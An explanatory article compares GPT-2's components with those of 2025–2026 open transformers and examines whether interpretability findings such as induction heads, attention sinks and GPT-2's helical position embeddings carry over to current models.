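# GPT-2's architecture and whether its interpretability findings hold in current transformers

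## GPT-2 and current language models, component by component

GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given a piece of text, it computes a probability for each possible next unit of text. To generate new text, a program draws a unit from those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Anyone can download the weights, and the smallest version runs on a laptop. That helped make GPT-2 one of the most studied models in interpretability, the field that tries to determine which computations a trained neural network performs.

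Most language models in use today are decoder-only transformers, like GPT-2. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a running survey of open models, notes how similar the models of 2024 and 2025 still look to GPT-2 in structure, and he describes the changes to position encoding, attention and activation function as minor refinements. That may be fair when comparing overall designs, but anyone who wants to reuse a finding about GPT-2's internals has to examine these refinements more closely, because each one changes an equation that the finding may depend on.

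*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes four sizes of GPT-2, with 12 to 48 layers, all trained on 40 GB of web text. Much interpretability work uses the smallest, GPT-2 small. The paper gives it 117 million parameters; OpenAI later corrected the figure to 124 million.

### How GPT-2 computes a prediction

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. The model holds one trained vector of 768 numbers for each vocabulary entry. It holds another trained vector of the same size for each of 1,024 positions, and these are its learned absolute position embeddings. For token $w_t$ at position $t$, the input is the sum of the two:

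$$x_t = E[w_t] + P[t]$$

The token now has a vector of its own, and every later step adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each made of an attention block followed by an MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network), and the update in each layer is

$$h = x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}_1(x)), \qquad x' = h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}_2(h))$$

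After 12 layers, the vector is the sum of 26 terms: a token embedding, a position embedding and the outputs of 24 blocks.

LN stands for LayerNorm. It subtracts the vector's mean $\mu$, divides by its standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies a learned gain $g$ and bias $b$ to each coordinate, with a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b$$

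GPT-2 uses pre-norm, meaning it normalises only the copy of the residual stream that each block takes as input. The stream itself passes from block to block unnormalised, so the equations don't limit how large any of its coordinates can grow.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads working in parallel, each on vectors of 64 numbers. From the normalised input $\tilde{x}$, a head computes a query, a key and a value at every position:

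$$q_t = W_Q\tilde{x}_t + b_Q, \qquad k_t = W_K\tilde{x}_t + b_K, \qquad v_t = W_V\tilde{x}_t + b_V$$

The score between the current position $t$ and a position $j$ is a scaled dot product, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}, \qquad a_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{t,i}}}$$

The sum runs only over positions up to $t$ so that the model can't use the text it is predicting. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, with a weight of 1. The head's output is the weighted average $\sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j} v_j$. A final matrix, $W_O$, maps the joined outputs of the 12 heads to 768 numbers.

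The MLP works on each position separately:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}) = W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_{\text{in}}\tilde{x} + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

The MLP has 3,072 hidden units, or neurons. Each neuron has one input weight vector, which determines what it responds to, and one output weight vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. The activation function is GELU, $\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Large positive inputs pass almost unchanged, large negative ones come out near zero, and the output never falls below about −0.17. The hidden size, GELU and the learned position embeddings come from GPT-2's predecessor, which Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the year before in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*.

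After the last layer adds its output, a final LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the model takes the vector's dot product with each of the 50,257 token embeddings. Another softmax turns the results, called logits, into probabilities for the next token. The model therefore uses the same embedding matrix for input and output. This matrix has 38.6 million parameters, nearly a third of the model's total.

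### Four replacements

The first replacement concerns position. GPT-2 adds position to the input once, so every block receives a mixture of what a token is and where it stands. Rotary position embedding (RoPE) adds nothing to the input. It acts inside each attention head, on queries and keys only. It groups their coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the position $t$. In the form that *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives for a head of size $d$, pair $i$ turns by

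$$\phi_i = \frac{t}{\theta^{2i/d}}$$

with $\theta$ usually 10,000 or more. Write $R_t$ for the whole set of rotations at position $t$. Rotations combine by adding angles, so

$$(R_t q)^\top (R_j k) = q^\top R_{j-t}\,k$$

and position enters the score only through the distance between the two tokens. With heads of size 128 and $\theta$ = 10,000, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens and the slowest about every 54,000. Developers adopted RoPE because it supplies relative position directly in attention without a table of learned positions, the reason *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) gives. GPT-2's table simply has no entry for token 1,025. The developers of Qwen3, a 2025 model family from Alibaba, could raise $\theta$ from 10,000 to 1,000,000 late in training and carry on with sequences of 32,768 tokens.

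In the MLP, most current models use SwiGLU, a gated design in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the input:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde{x}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde{x}) \odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde{x}\big), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

GeGLU is the same as SwiGLU but uses GELU in place of SiLU. In both, a neuron has two input weight vectors and one output weight vector, and a large activation can be positive or negative because the second factor can take either sign. The extra matrix would make the MLP half again as large, so designers make the hidden layer narrower. For a model width of 4,096, Oakland University's lecture notes *Modern Transformer Upgrades* give 134.2 million parameters for the older design with 16,384 neurons and 135.3 million for SwiGLU with 11,008. Designers adopt the gated version because it performs better at about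 the same size.

RMSNorm drops two steps from LayerNorm, the subtraction of the mean and the learned bias:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i^2 + \epsilon}}$$

Here $d$ is the width of the vector. Developers adopted RMSNorm because it takes less computation than LayerNorm. For a vector whose mean is zero, the two give the same result apart from LayerNorm's bias. In a pre-norm model, the next weight matrix can absorb the gain $g$, so *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) leaves $g$ out of its formulas.

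The last of the four, grouped-query attention (GQA), is a way to save memory. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so as not to recompute them, and this store (the key-value cache) grows with every token. In GPT-2 each head has keys and values of its own. Under GQA several query heads share one set. With $h_q$ query heads and $h_{kv}$ key-value heads, query head $i$ uses key-value head

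$$\left\lceil i \cdot \frac{h_{kv}}{h_q} \right\rceil$$

Qwen3 8B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads in each layer, so its key-value cache is a quarter of the size it would be with one key-value head per query head. Each group of four query heads shares the same keys and values, but each head still computes its own attention weights. *TinyLlama* (2024) cites less memory traffic and faster generation as the reasons for this sharing.

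These parts spread in large part through Llama, the open model family that Meta began releasing in 2023. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined the reference code of open models in a widely used library and found that 39 of the 48 architectures added in 2025 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model, most often Llama. He notes that some of this reuse reflects how the library's maintainers write code. Still, Qwen3's attention class differs from Llama's by two added lines, two changed lines and an optional switch.

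Most of the reasons above come from the models' developers, who seldom test each change separately. In a sample of 40 technical reports, Türkoğlu counted 73 claimed innovations in architecture or training, and 19 of them came with a comparison that changed only the innovation in question.

### Biases, tied embeddings and the missing start token

Three smaller features of GPT-2 look like bookkeeping, and bear directly on what attention can do.

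One is the set of biases $b_Q$, $b_K$ and $b_V$. Write $\hat{q}_t$ and $\hat{k}_j$ for the query and key without them. Before scaling, the score is then

$$\hat{q}_t\cdot\hat{k}_j + b_Q\cdot\hat{k}_j + \hat{q}_t\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot b_K$$

The last two terms are the same for every $j$, and adding a constant to all the scores leaves a softmax unchanged, so GPT-2's key bias has no effect on attention. The query bias does have an effect, because the term $b_Q\cdot\hat{k}_j$ lets a head attend more to certain tokens whatever the current token is. The value bias adds a constant vector to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one.

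With RoPE, the term with the key bias depends on distance and no longer cancels, and $b_Q^\top R_{j-t}\, b_K$ becomes a preference for certain distances regardless of content. This helps explain a choice described in the first *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), which was to remove most biases but keep those on queries, keys and values to help the model handle texts longer than its training sequences. Llama has none of these biases, and Qwen3 dropped them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) states that the linear layers in Arcee AI's Trinity models have no biases. The exception among well-known models is gpt-oss, the pair of open models that OpenAI published in 2025, which has biases on queries, keys, values and the attention output, according to the code walkthrough *GPT-OSS Inference from Scratch*.

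The second feature is the tied embedding matrix, which is shared between input and output. Whether a model ties its embeddings depends more on its size than on its release date. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists tied embeddings for the dense models up to 4 billion parameters and separate matrices from 8 billion upward. The matrices are also separate in gpt-oss, since OpenAI counts 1.16 billion embedding parameters, twice the product of the model's vocabulary size (201,088) and its width (2,880). By the same arithmetic, Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model from Google DeepMind, still ties them, since its 1.41 billion embedding parameters make up a single matrix.

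GPT-2 also lacks a separate start token. The only special token in its vocabulary marks the end of a text, and an input can begin with any ordinary token. Researchers sometimes add the end-of-text token to the start of the input, so two GPT-2 experiments can differ on this point and both be valid. Llama and Gemma models are designed for sequences that begin with a dedicated start token, so their first position always holds the same token. Qwen models, like GPT-2, have no dedicated start token.

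### GPT-2 beside four open models

The table compares GPT-2 small with four models from 2025 and 2026: Qwen3, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Olmo 3, which is from the Allen Institute for AI. The design choices come from the developers' accounts: the Qwen3 report, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and *Olmo 3* (2025) with the report on its predecessor, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). Some dimensions missing from those accounts come from *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) for Qwen3, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) for Olmo 3, and *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) for Gemma 4.

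| | GPT-2 small | Qwen3 8B | Olmo 3 7B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2025 | 2025 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Layers | 12 | 36 | 32 | 24 | 60 |
| Width of residual stream | 768 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 2,880 | 5,376 |
| Query / key-value heads per layer | 12 / 12 | 32 / 8 | 32 / 32 | 64 / 8 | 32 / 16 (windowed layers), 32 / 4 (full layers) |
| Position | learned vectors | RoPE | RoPE | RoPE | RoPE; on a quarter of the pairs in full layers |
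| MLP | GELU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU | SwiGLU, 4 of 32 experts per token | GeGLU |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm on block inputs | RMSNorm on block inputs | RMSNorm on block outputs | RMSNorm on block inputs | RMSNorm on inputs and outputs |
| Query-key normalisation | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Query, key and value biases | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Input and output embeddings | tied | separate | separate | separate | tied |
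| Layers with full attention | all | all | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 6 |

No two models in the table differ in only one row, and they also differ in training data and training length, so comparing GPT-2 with any one of them cannot by itself show which component is responsible for a difference in findings. Current models also differ in design. Olmo 3 7B, for example, does not share keys across attention heads, and it normalises in a different place from Qwen3.

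### Later departures

The table also lists several changes beyond the four replacements. One is query-key normalisation (QK-norm), which applies RMSNorm to each query and key before the dot product. This bounds the scores, which can otherwise grow during training until the run becomes unstable. Qwen Team added QK-norm when they removed the biases, and they give stable training as their reason for adding it.

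Olmo 3 keeps an arrangement from OLMo 2 that moves the normalisation from a block's input to its output:

$$h = x + \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathrm{Attn}(x))$$

In OLMo 2's version, the stream remains a running sum, as in GPT-2, but the normalisation and its gain fix the scale of what any one block can add. The post-norm of the original 2017 transformer instead computes $\mathrm{Norm}(x + \mathrm{Attn}(x))$, which rescales the stream itself at every block. *LayerRoPE* (2026) distinguishes the two, which are easy to confuse. Gemma 4 and Trinity normalise both the input and the output of each block.

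A further change gives an attention head a way to contribute little. GPT-2's weights must sum to one, so a head always outputs some average of values, even where no earlier token is of any use to it. In gpt-oss each head has a learned number $c$ in the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{e^{c} + \sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{t,i}}}$$

This learned sink term has no value vector, as *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) notes, so the weight it absorbs adds nothing to the output, and the weights on real tokens can now sum to almost zero. Trinity achieves a similar effect with gated attention. It computes $\sigma(W_G\,\tilde{x}_t)$, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 ($\sigma$ is the sigmoid function), and multiplies the heads' outputs by it, coordinate by coordinate, before $W_O$. The 688-billion-parameter Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026)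 has a gate specific to each head and another gate directly after RMSNorm, which its developers added to make training more stable and curb outliers in the stream.

Many models also limit how far back a head can attend in some layers. In gpt-oss, every second layer has a window of 128 tokens. Gemma 4 31B has five layers with a 1,024-token window for each layer with full attention, and Olmo 3 has three with a 4,096-token window. In these windowed layers, a token far into a text cannot attend to the first token. Position encoding can also differ between layers. Trinity applies RoPE in its windowed layers and uses no position encoding in its full-attention layers. Gemma 4's full-attention layers rotate a quarter of the coordinate pairs and, in the larger models, reuse the keys as values.

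Mixture-of-experts models such as gpt-oss and Trinity replace the single MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Which neurons can fire on a token therefore depends on the router's choice.

Qwen3.5, the successor to Qwen3, departs furthest from GPT-2 here. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that carries a fixed-size summary and updates it at each token. These layers have no softmax attention pattern to compare with GPT-2's. Only the fourth layer computes attention weights over earlier tokens, with a gate on its output and rotation on a quarter of its coordinates.

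### Terms for what researchers find inside the models

A circuit is a set of model components that researchers have shown, by intervening on them, to carry out a particular function. The most common intervention is ablation, which means removing a component, or replacing its output with something uninformative, and measuring what changes. Researchers also use "ablation" to mean leaving a component out before training. A controlled training run is a careful version of this, in which researchers train two models from scratch that differ in one component or setting and compare the results.

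Two kinds of attention head come up often. A previous-token head attends mainly to the token before the current one. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. For example, if a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", the head raises the probability of "Dalloway" after a second "Mrs".

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its content. A massive activation is an extremely large value in a few coordinates of the residual stream at a few tokens, which Sun and colleagues call spike tokens. Attention sinks and massive activations often involve the same token. A rogue dimension is a coordinate whose mean or variance across tokens is so large that it dominates cosine similarity, the usual measure of how similar two vectors are.

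## Three views of what carries over from GPT-2

Researchers disagree about how much of what they found in GPT-2 also holds in current models. Some expect any good language model to converge on similar internals. Others expect the same phenomena but with different circuits producing them. A third group attributes much of what researchers see to design choices, such as where a model applies normalisation. Part of the disagreement is about what "carries over" means.

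### Four things that can carry over

Findings about GPT-2's induction heads can carry over to another model to different degrees. The least that can carry over is the phenomenon, meaning that the other model also raises the probability of B when given a text of the form A B … A. It may also have a component with the same role, here an induction head. The mechanism may match as well. In a transformer's induction circuit, a previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to B's vector the information that A came before it, and the induction head uses that information to attend to B. Finally, the same weights or coordinates may matter, so that, for example, head 5 of layer 5 does the same job in both models.

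There is no reason to expect that last match. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, even for two models with the same design and data. The order of the residual stream's coordinates is also arbitrary, because reordering them consistently in every weight matrix doesn't change what the model computes.

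Trott lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond: function, depth in the network, time of appearance in training, relation to other components, and region of weight space. Induction heads look like the most promising case because they correspond in the first four ways. They occur in models of many sizes at similar relative depths, form at similar points in training, and work with a previous-token head.

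### The universality thesis

Olah and colleagues set out the universality thesis in 2020, writing about image models. In the passage Trott quotes, they imagine that in the best case, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it across many models. If the thesis were mostly false, researchers would have to study a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also allowed for the possibility that the thesis is partly true.

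For language models, the argument is that they all learn the same task, next-token prediction. Text repeats itself, so a model that can look up what followed a word the last time it appeared will predict better, whatever its position encoding or activation function. Findings about mechanisms that this task requires should therefore recur in any model that predicts well, and larger models should resemble one another more than smaller ones do.

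In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the thesis into a weak form, in which models converge on the same algorithms, and a strong form, in which their internal representations also converge. They find support for the weak form in attention patterns, features and circuits that recur across models. The strong form has less support, and much of that support comes from similarity scores that recent studies found fragile. They add that if only the weak form holds, even a complete account of one model may not generalise to others.

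A demanding test is to compare a transformer with a model that has no attention heads. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Pythia is a family of transformers that the research group EleutherAI trained for scientific study. Mamba is a recurrent design that carries a fixed-size state and updates it at each token. The two models use the same tokenizer and learned from the same text. For every layer of both, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature $i$, searched for the Mamba feature $j$ whose activations correlate with it best:

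$$\rho_i = \max_j\, \mathrm{corr}\big(v_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, v_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big)$$

Here $v$ lists a feature's activation on every token. The average of $\rho_i$ was 0.74. As baselines, Wang and colleagues also compared features from a second Pythia model, trained from a different random seed, which gave 0.76, and from a second set of autoencoders trained on the original Pythia model, which gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Single neurons showed almost no match between Pythia and Mamba.

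This is good evidence that the two models detect many of the same things, though it probably overstates their similarity a little. Mamba has twice as many layers, so the search there had twice as many candidates. The best matches were also mostly simple features that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, while more complex ones tended to score between 0.3 and 0.8. And a correlation shows that two features respond to the same tokens, but not how each model uses those features. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) gives a much less favourable comparison of Mamba and transformers, with a similarity of 0.78 for activations but 0.23 for function, and only 5% of features transferable. Its measures differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

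Wang and colleagues also traced induction in Mamba by replacing selected activations with those from an altered text. The state in layer 17 mattered most. A short convolution, which mixes each token with its nearest predecessors, combines A and B and writes the pair into the state one position after B. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from the state. In a transformer, the pairing happens at B itself. Wang and colleagues call this the same algorithm, since both models store a pair of tokens and look it up later, but they did not measure how similar the circuits are. Induction therefore occurs in Mamba too, with a convolution replacing the previous-token head. Whether the mechanism is the same depends on how detailed the description is.

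Two other comparisons suggest that models are more alike in what they compute than in where they compute it. *Beyond Patching* (2026) used gradients to group a dozen tasks by how similarly a model handles them. The groups for GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M differed in the placement of only one task. But GPT-2 small has many heads in its first three layers that are used for all the tasks, and intervening on them has an effect. Pythia differs both in where such heads are and in whether intervening on them has an effect. *What, Where, and How* (2026) reports a similar pattern in code models, with the layers that represent code structure coming early in DeepSeek and late in Qwen.

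### The same phenomenon through different circuits

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, argue that the same phenomenon can appear across models even when the circuit behind it differs. They traced GPT-2 small's attention sink to three interacting parts: the query bias, the first MLP's transformation of the first position vector, and structure in the key weights. They also cite earlier studies that found sinks in models without query biases, which are common, and in experimental transformers without MLPs or without position encoding.

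They argue that the sink meets some computational need, and that training meets that need with whatever components the model has. If they are right, GPT-2 is a good guide to which phenomena to look for but not to how to remove them, because a fix aimed at one component works only in models where that component is part of the circuit.

The evidence shows that GPT-2's specific weights and biases don't carry over, which is a narrower claim than "different circuits" suggests. Whether the computation differs too is still open. A model without query biases can't use GPT-2's exact pathway, but it may do much the same thing by other means. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if some feature of the residual stream is constant, the part of $W_Q$ that multiplies it can stand in for a bias. They traced the circuit only in GPT-2 small and left the circuits of other models to future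 work.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) finds that circuits differ between architectures in models of about a billion parameters. If that persists at 70 billion parameters and above, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Mistral Large, and researchers would have to map each large model separately. The paper also raises the possibility that regularities hold within a class of models, even if not across classes. For example, mixture-of-experts models of that size might all build their circuits for composed tasks on previous-token heads.

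### Design as the explanation

The case for design begins with phenomena that researchers can separate by changing a component. Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations and attention sinks occur together largely because of pre-norm, and that a different normalisation can suppress the massive activations while leaving the sinks in place. They also report that suppressing either one did not make the model worse at language modelling. This counts against the universality thesis, because if next-token prediction required massive activations, the model should predict less well without them.

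It also seems to conflict with Ran-Milo and colleagues, who describe a computational need for sinks. The two views conflict less if that need comes from softmax attention, whose weights must sum to one, rather than from language. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite a proof that certain attention computations require sinks, and they also note reports of architectures with little or no sink, including gated attention.

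*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) applies the design argument to circuits. It reports that circuits involve far fewer heads in Qwen2.5, which uses grouped-query attention, than in Pythia, which does not.

On the design view, a GPT-2 finding should carry over to models that keep the component responsible for it. GPT-2, Llama and Qwen3 all use pre-norm, so on Sun and colleagues' account massive activations and sinks should coincide in all three. Olmo 3 normalises the outputs of its blocks instead, so it might differ.

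### Training and chance

Explanations that involve neither the task nor the architecture complicate each of these views. Trott writes a trained model as $m_{A,\theta,D}$, with architecture $A$, initial parameters $\theta$ and training data $D$. GPT-2 and Qwen3 differ in all three. Venkatesh concedes that Pythia and Qwen2.5 differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as in attention, and says that comparing matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention would isolate the effect of attention. Sun and colleagues identify the distribution of text lengths in training, which is not part of the architecture, as one of the two main causes of sinks.

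Similarities need the same caution. Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same text, which makes it easier to compare their architectures, but the comparison doesn't show how much of their similarity comes from that text.

Differences between models can also come from the random seed. Trott found that previous-token heads appear at about the same time in Pythia models with different seeds, though not reliably in the same layers. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) warns against treating a circuit from one trained model as definitive until researchers have found it under several random initialisations. A comparison of GPT-2 and Llama therefore needs a baseline for how much models differ by seed alone, and Wang and colleagues' figure of 0.76 for two Pythia seeds provides one.

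### Whether to keep using GPT-2

Researchers who still choose GPT-2 mostly give practical reasons. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which concerns language learning and not interpretability, compares GPT-2 small to the white mouse in biology. The model is small, its weights are open, and experimenters can control its training precisely. The paper also says that results on GPT-2 transfer easily to most language models because its architecture is representative, but this is the point in dispute. The *Model Selection Guide*, which is undated and informal, says that researchers also have more tools for GPT-2 and Pythia than for Mistral's models.

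*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes GPT-2 small among its four models. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers have studied it heavily, but warn that it may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms from larger models trained on more data. In one task, the model must identify an indirect object. If Mary and John go to a shop and John gives an apple to someone, the model should predict "Mary". GPT-2 small got 92% of these right, compared with 71% for Llama 3.1 8B. But GPT-2 small scored 0% on two-digit addition, 10% on two-digit subtraction, 6% on simple multiple-choice questions and 3% on school science questions. Mueller and colleagues hold that a mechanistic analysis generally makes sense only if the model can do the task, which rules out GPT-2 small for most of their benchmark.

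The broader objection is that the field has studied too few kinds of models. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the vast majority of the research has covered three groups: convolutional networks for images, models based on BERT (an earlier text model), and GPT-style text models. Most of it does not distinguish observations specific to one model from more general ones. Convenience is also a weaker reason for this narrow focus than it used to be, because TransformerLens, the software library that Venkatesh used, now loads more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families.

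If researchers can run an automated search on each new model, they may have less need to extrapolate from GPT-2. Trott argues that they would still need a theory of which models resemble each other, and in what respects, to make sense of the results. For now, GPT-2 small remains a sensible place to try out a new method, because researchers already know roughly what the method should find for indirect objects. Its usefulness for testing is not a reason to expect the same circuit in Qwen3.

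### Questions that evidence could answer

The disagreements come down to questions that experiments can address:

- Do previous-token heads in models with RoPE depend on the rotations, so that disabling the rotations stops those heads from finding the previous token?
- Do a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity in current models too, and does this come from extreme values at a few tokens or from a large mean across all tokens?
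- When researchers trace the first-token sink in a model without query biases, do they find a substitute for the bias or a different computation?
- If two models differ only in how they normalise, do massive activations and sinks disappear together, and does prediction get worse?
- Given the same training data, do gated MLPs learn the same kinds of neurons as GELU MLPs, in similar proportions?
- Does replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm change which components appear responsible for a prediction?
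- If two models differ only in whether their heads share keys and values, does the one that shares them lose an ability after fewer ablations?
- In each case, is the difference between two designs larger than the difference between two seeds of one design, or between two lengths of training?

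## The geometry of GPT-2's position vectors

GPT-2 represents position in its input with a single matrix, $P$, which has 1,024 rows and 768 columns. Each row is a separate set of trained numbers, and nothing in the architecture requires row 500 to resemble row 501. But after training, neighbouring rows are nearly parallel, and together the rows trace a smooth curve. A model with RoPE has no such matrix, so it can't have this curve, though the reasons for the curve's shape might still apply.

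### A helix in 768 dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In GPT-2 small, three directions account for about 90% of the variance of the position vectors, and the vectors form a helix when plotted along them. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) notes that descriptions of this helix go back to 2022. GPT-2 medium and large also have a clear helix, but GPT-2 XL does not. Stanford researchers trained five models with GPT-2's architecture on a public imitation of its training data. These models also have helices, but with more turns and a rougher line.

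The first and last rows are outliers. The first lies far from the curve, and attention treats that position differently from all others. Farrell found the same two exceptions in a much smaller network in *Positional Embeddings in a 2-layer attention-only transformer model*. The last vector there sits almost at the origin of the plot, as one would expect, because no later token attends to that position and its vector therefore receives little training. The other vectors in Farrell's model form a helix, and the model has no MLPs, so MLPs can't be necessary for the shape.

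GPT-2's first hundred or so position vectors are more spread out than the rest, and without them three directions capture noticeably more of the variance. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, plotted the lengths of the position vectors in GPT-2 small, medium and large and found that they vary only moderately after the first hundred.

The position vectors barely overlap with the token embeddings. The largest cosine similarity Gibson found between a token embedding and a position vector is 0.15, for a glitch token, one of a few vocabulary entries on which the model behaves strangely. The leading directions of $P$ line up with the directions that the token embeddings use least, and they concentrate on roughly 40 of the 768 coordinates. GPT-2 therefore comes close to storing the two vectors side by side, even though it adds them.

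### Why a curve helps attention compare distances

Many regularities in text depend on how far apart two words are and hardly at all on where in the text they stand. An attention head that looks one token back should therefore do so at position 20 and at position 900, with the same weights. Suppose the position vectors form an exact helix:

$$p_t = (r\cos\omega t,\; r\sin\omega t,\; ct)$$

Moving $n$ positions along it rotates the first two coordinates by $\omega n$ and adds $cn$ to the third, whatever $t$ is. A head can build that rotation into its query and key weights. The circular part then contributes

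$$r^2\cos\big(\omega(t-n-j)\big)$$

to the score between positions $t$ and $j$, which peaks at $j = t-n$. Yamamoto and Matsuzaki (2023), in *Absolute Position Embedding Learns Sinusoid-like Waves for Attention Based on Relative Position*, describe heads that do this in models with learned positions, by shifting the phases of wave-like components in the query and key. RoPE supplies the same kind of rotation ready-made, with fixed frequencies.

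If GPT-2's position vectors lay on a straight line, with $p_t$ equal to $t$ times a fixed vector, the query and the key would each grow linearly with position. For a query at position $t$, the attention score would then be a linear function of the key's position $j$, so it would peak at either the first token or the current one, never at a token in between. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about counting. It notes that with a one-dimensional code, comparing two numbers by a dot product only multiplies them, which gives no natural threshold.

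So the position vectors must lie on a curve, but curves other than a helix would also work. On the parabola $p_t = (t, t^2)$, for example, a head could compute $2(t-n)j - j^2$, which also peaks at $j = t-n$. But the second coordinate grows too large. At position 1,000 it is a million times its value at position 1, and scaling everything down would crowd the early positions together until the head could no longer separate them.

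Together, the two requirements lead to rotations. If the same linear map $M$ takes every position vector to the next, then $p_t = M^t p_0$. For the vectors to go through a thousand steps without blowing up or shrinking toward zero, $M$ has to act, in suitable coordinates, as a rotation in one or more planes, perhaps with some directions left fixed. Every coordinate of $p_t$ is then a sum of sinusoids. This derivation rests on two assumptions and doesn't show whether training imposes them on GPT-2.

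If the helix turned once over the whole context, neighbouring positions would differ by about a third of a degree, which is too small a difference to separate them well. The remaining tenth of the variance may therefore matter more than its size suggests to a head that attends to the previous token.

### Which explanations have support

The bounded-norm explanation has the most concrete evidence, although it comes from toy models. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. Projection can produce the same ripples. In 150 dimensions, it is easy to arrange vectors so that each resembles only its neighbours. When these vectors are projected onto five dimensions, the similarity between two points drops below zero with distance and then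 rises again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, and they name GPT-2's position vectors as one of the earliest cases.

However, the simulation imposes a fixed norm and a small number of dimensions, whereas GPT-2's position vectors have 768 dimensions available. The simulation therefore doesn't explain why the trained vectors use so few.

LayerNorm gives a reason to keep the norms steady. Once the constants are folded into the next weights, the token's part of the first attention block's input is roughly

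$$\frac{E[w_t]}{\lVert E[w_t]+P[t]\rVert} \approx \frac{E[w_t]}{\sqrt{\lVert E[w_t]\rVert^2+\lVert P[t]\rVert^2}}$$

where the approximation uses the near-orthogonality of the two vectors. If $\lVert P[t]\rVert$ varied a lot, the same word would arrive at a different scale depending on where it stood. With a constant norm this interference disappears, which is Gibson's argument. LayerNorm also penalises a straight line directly, because normalisation discards length and a ray from the origin has nothing else to offer. All of this shows that a curve of constant norm would be useful under LayerNorm. That GPT-2 learned one for this reason is still a conjecture, and the obvious test is to train the model without LayerNorm and see whether the helix forms.

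*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) analyzes translation symmetry for word embeddings rather than position vectors. For words such as the names of months, how often two occur near each other in text depends mostly on the interval between them. The paper proves that word embedding models trained on such statistics represent the months by sinusoids, because a matrix whose entries depend only on distance around a circle has sinusoids as its eigenvectors. It also derives sinusoids for sequences with two ends, such as years, when the statistics decay exponentially with distance.

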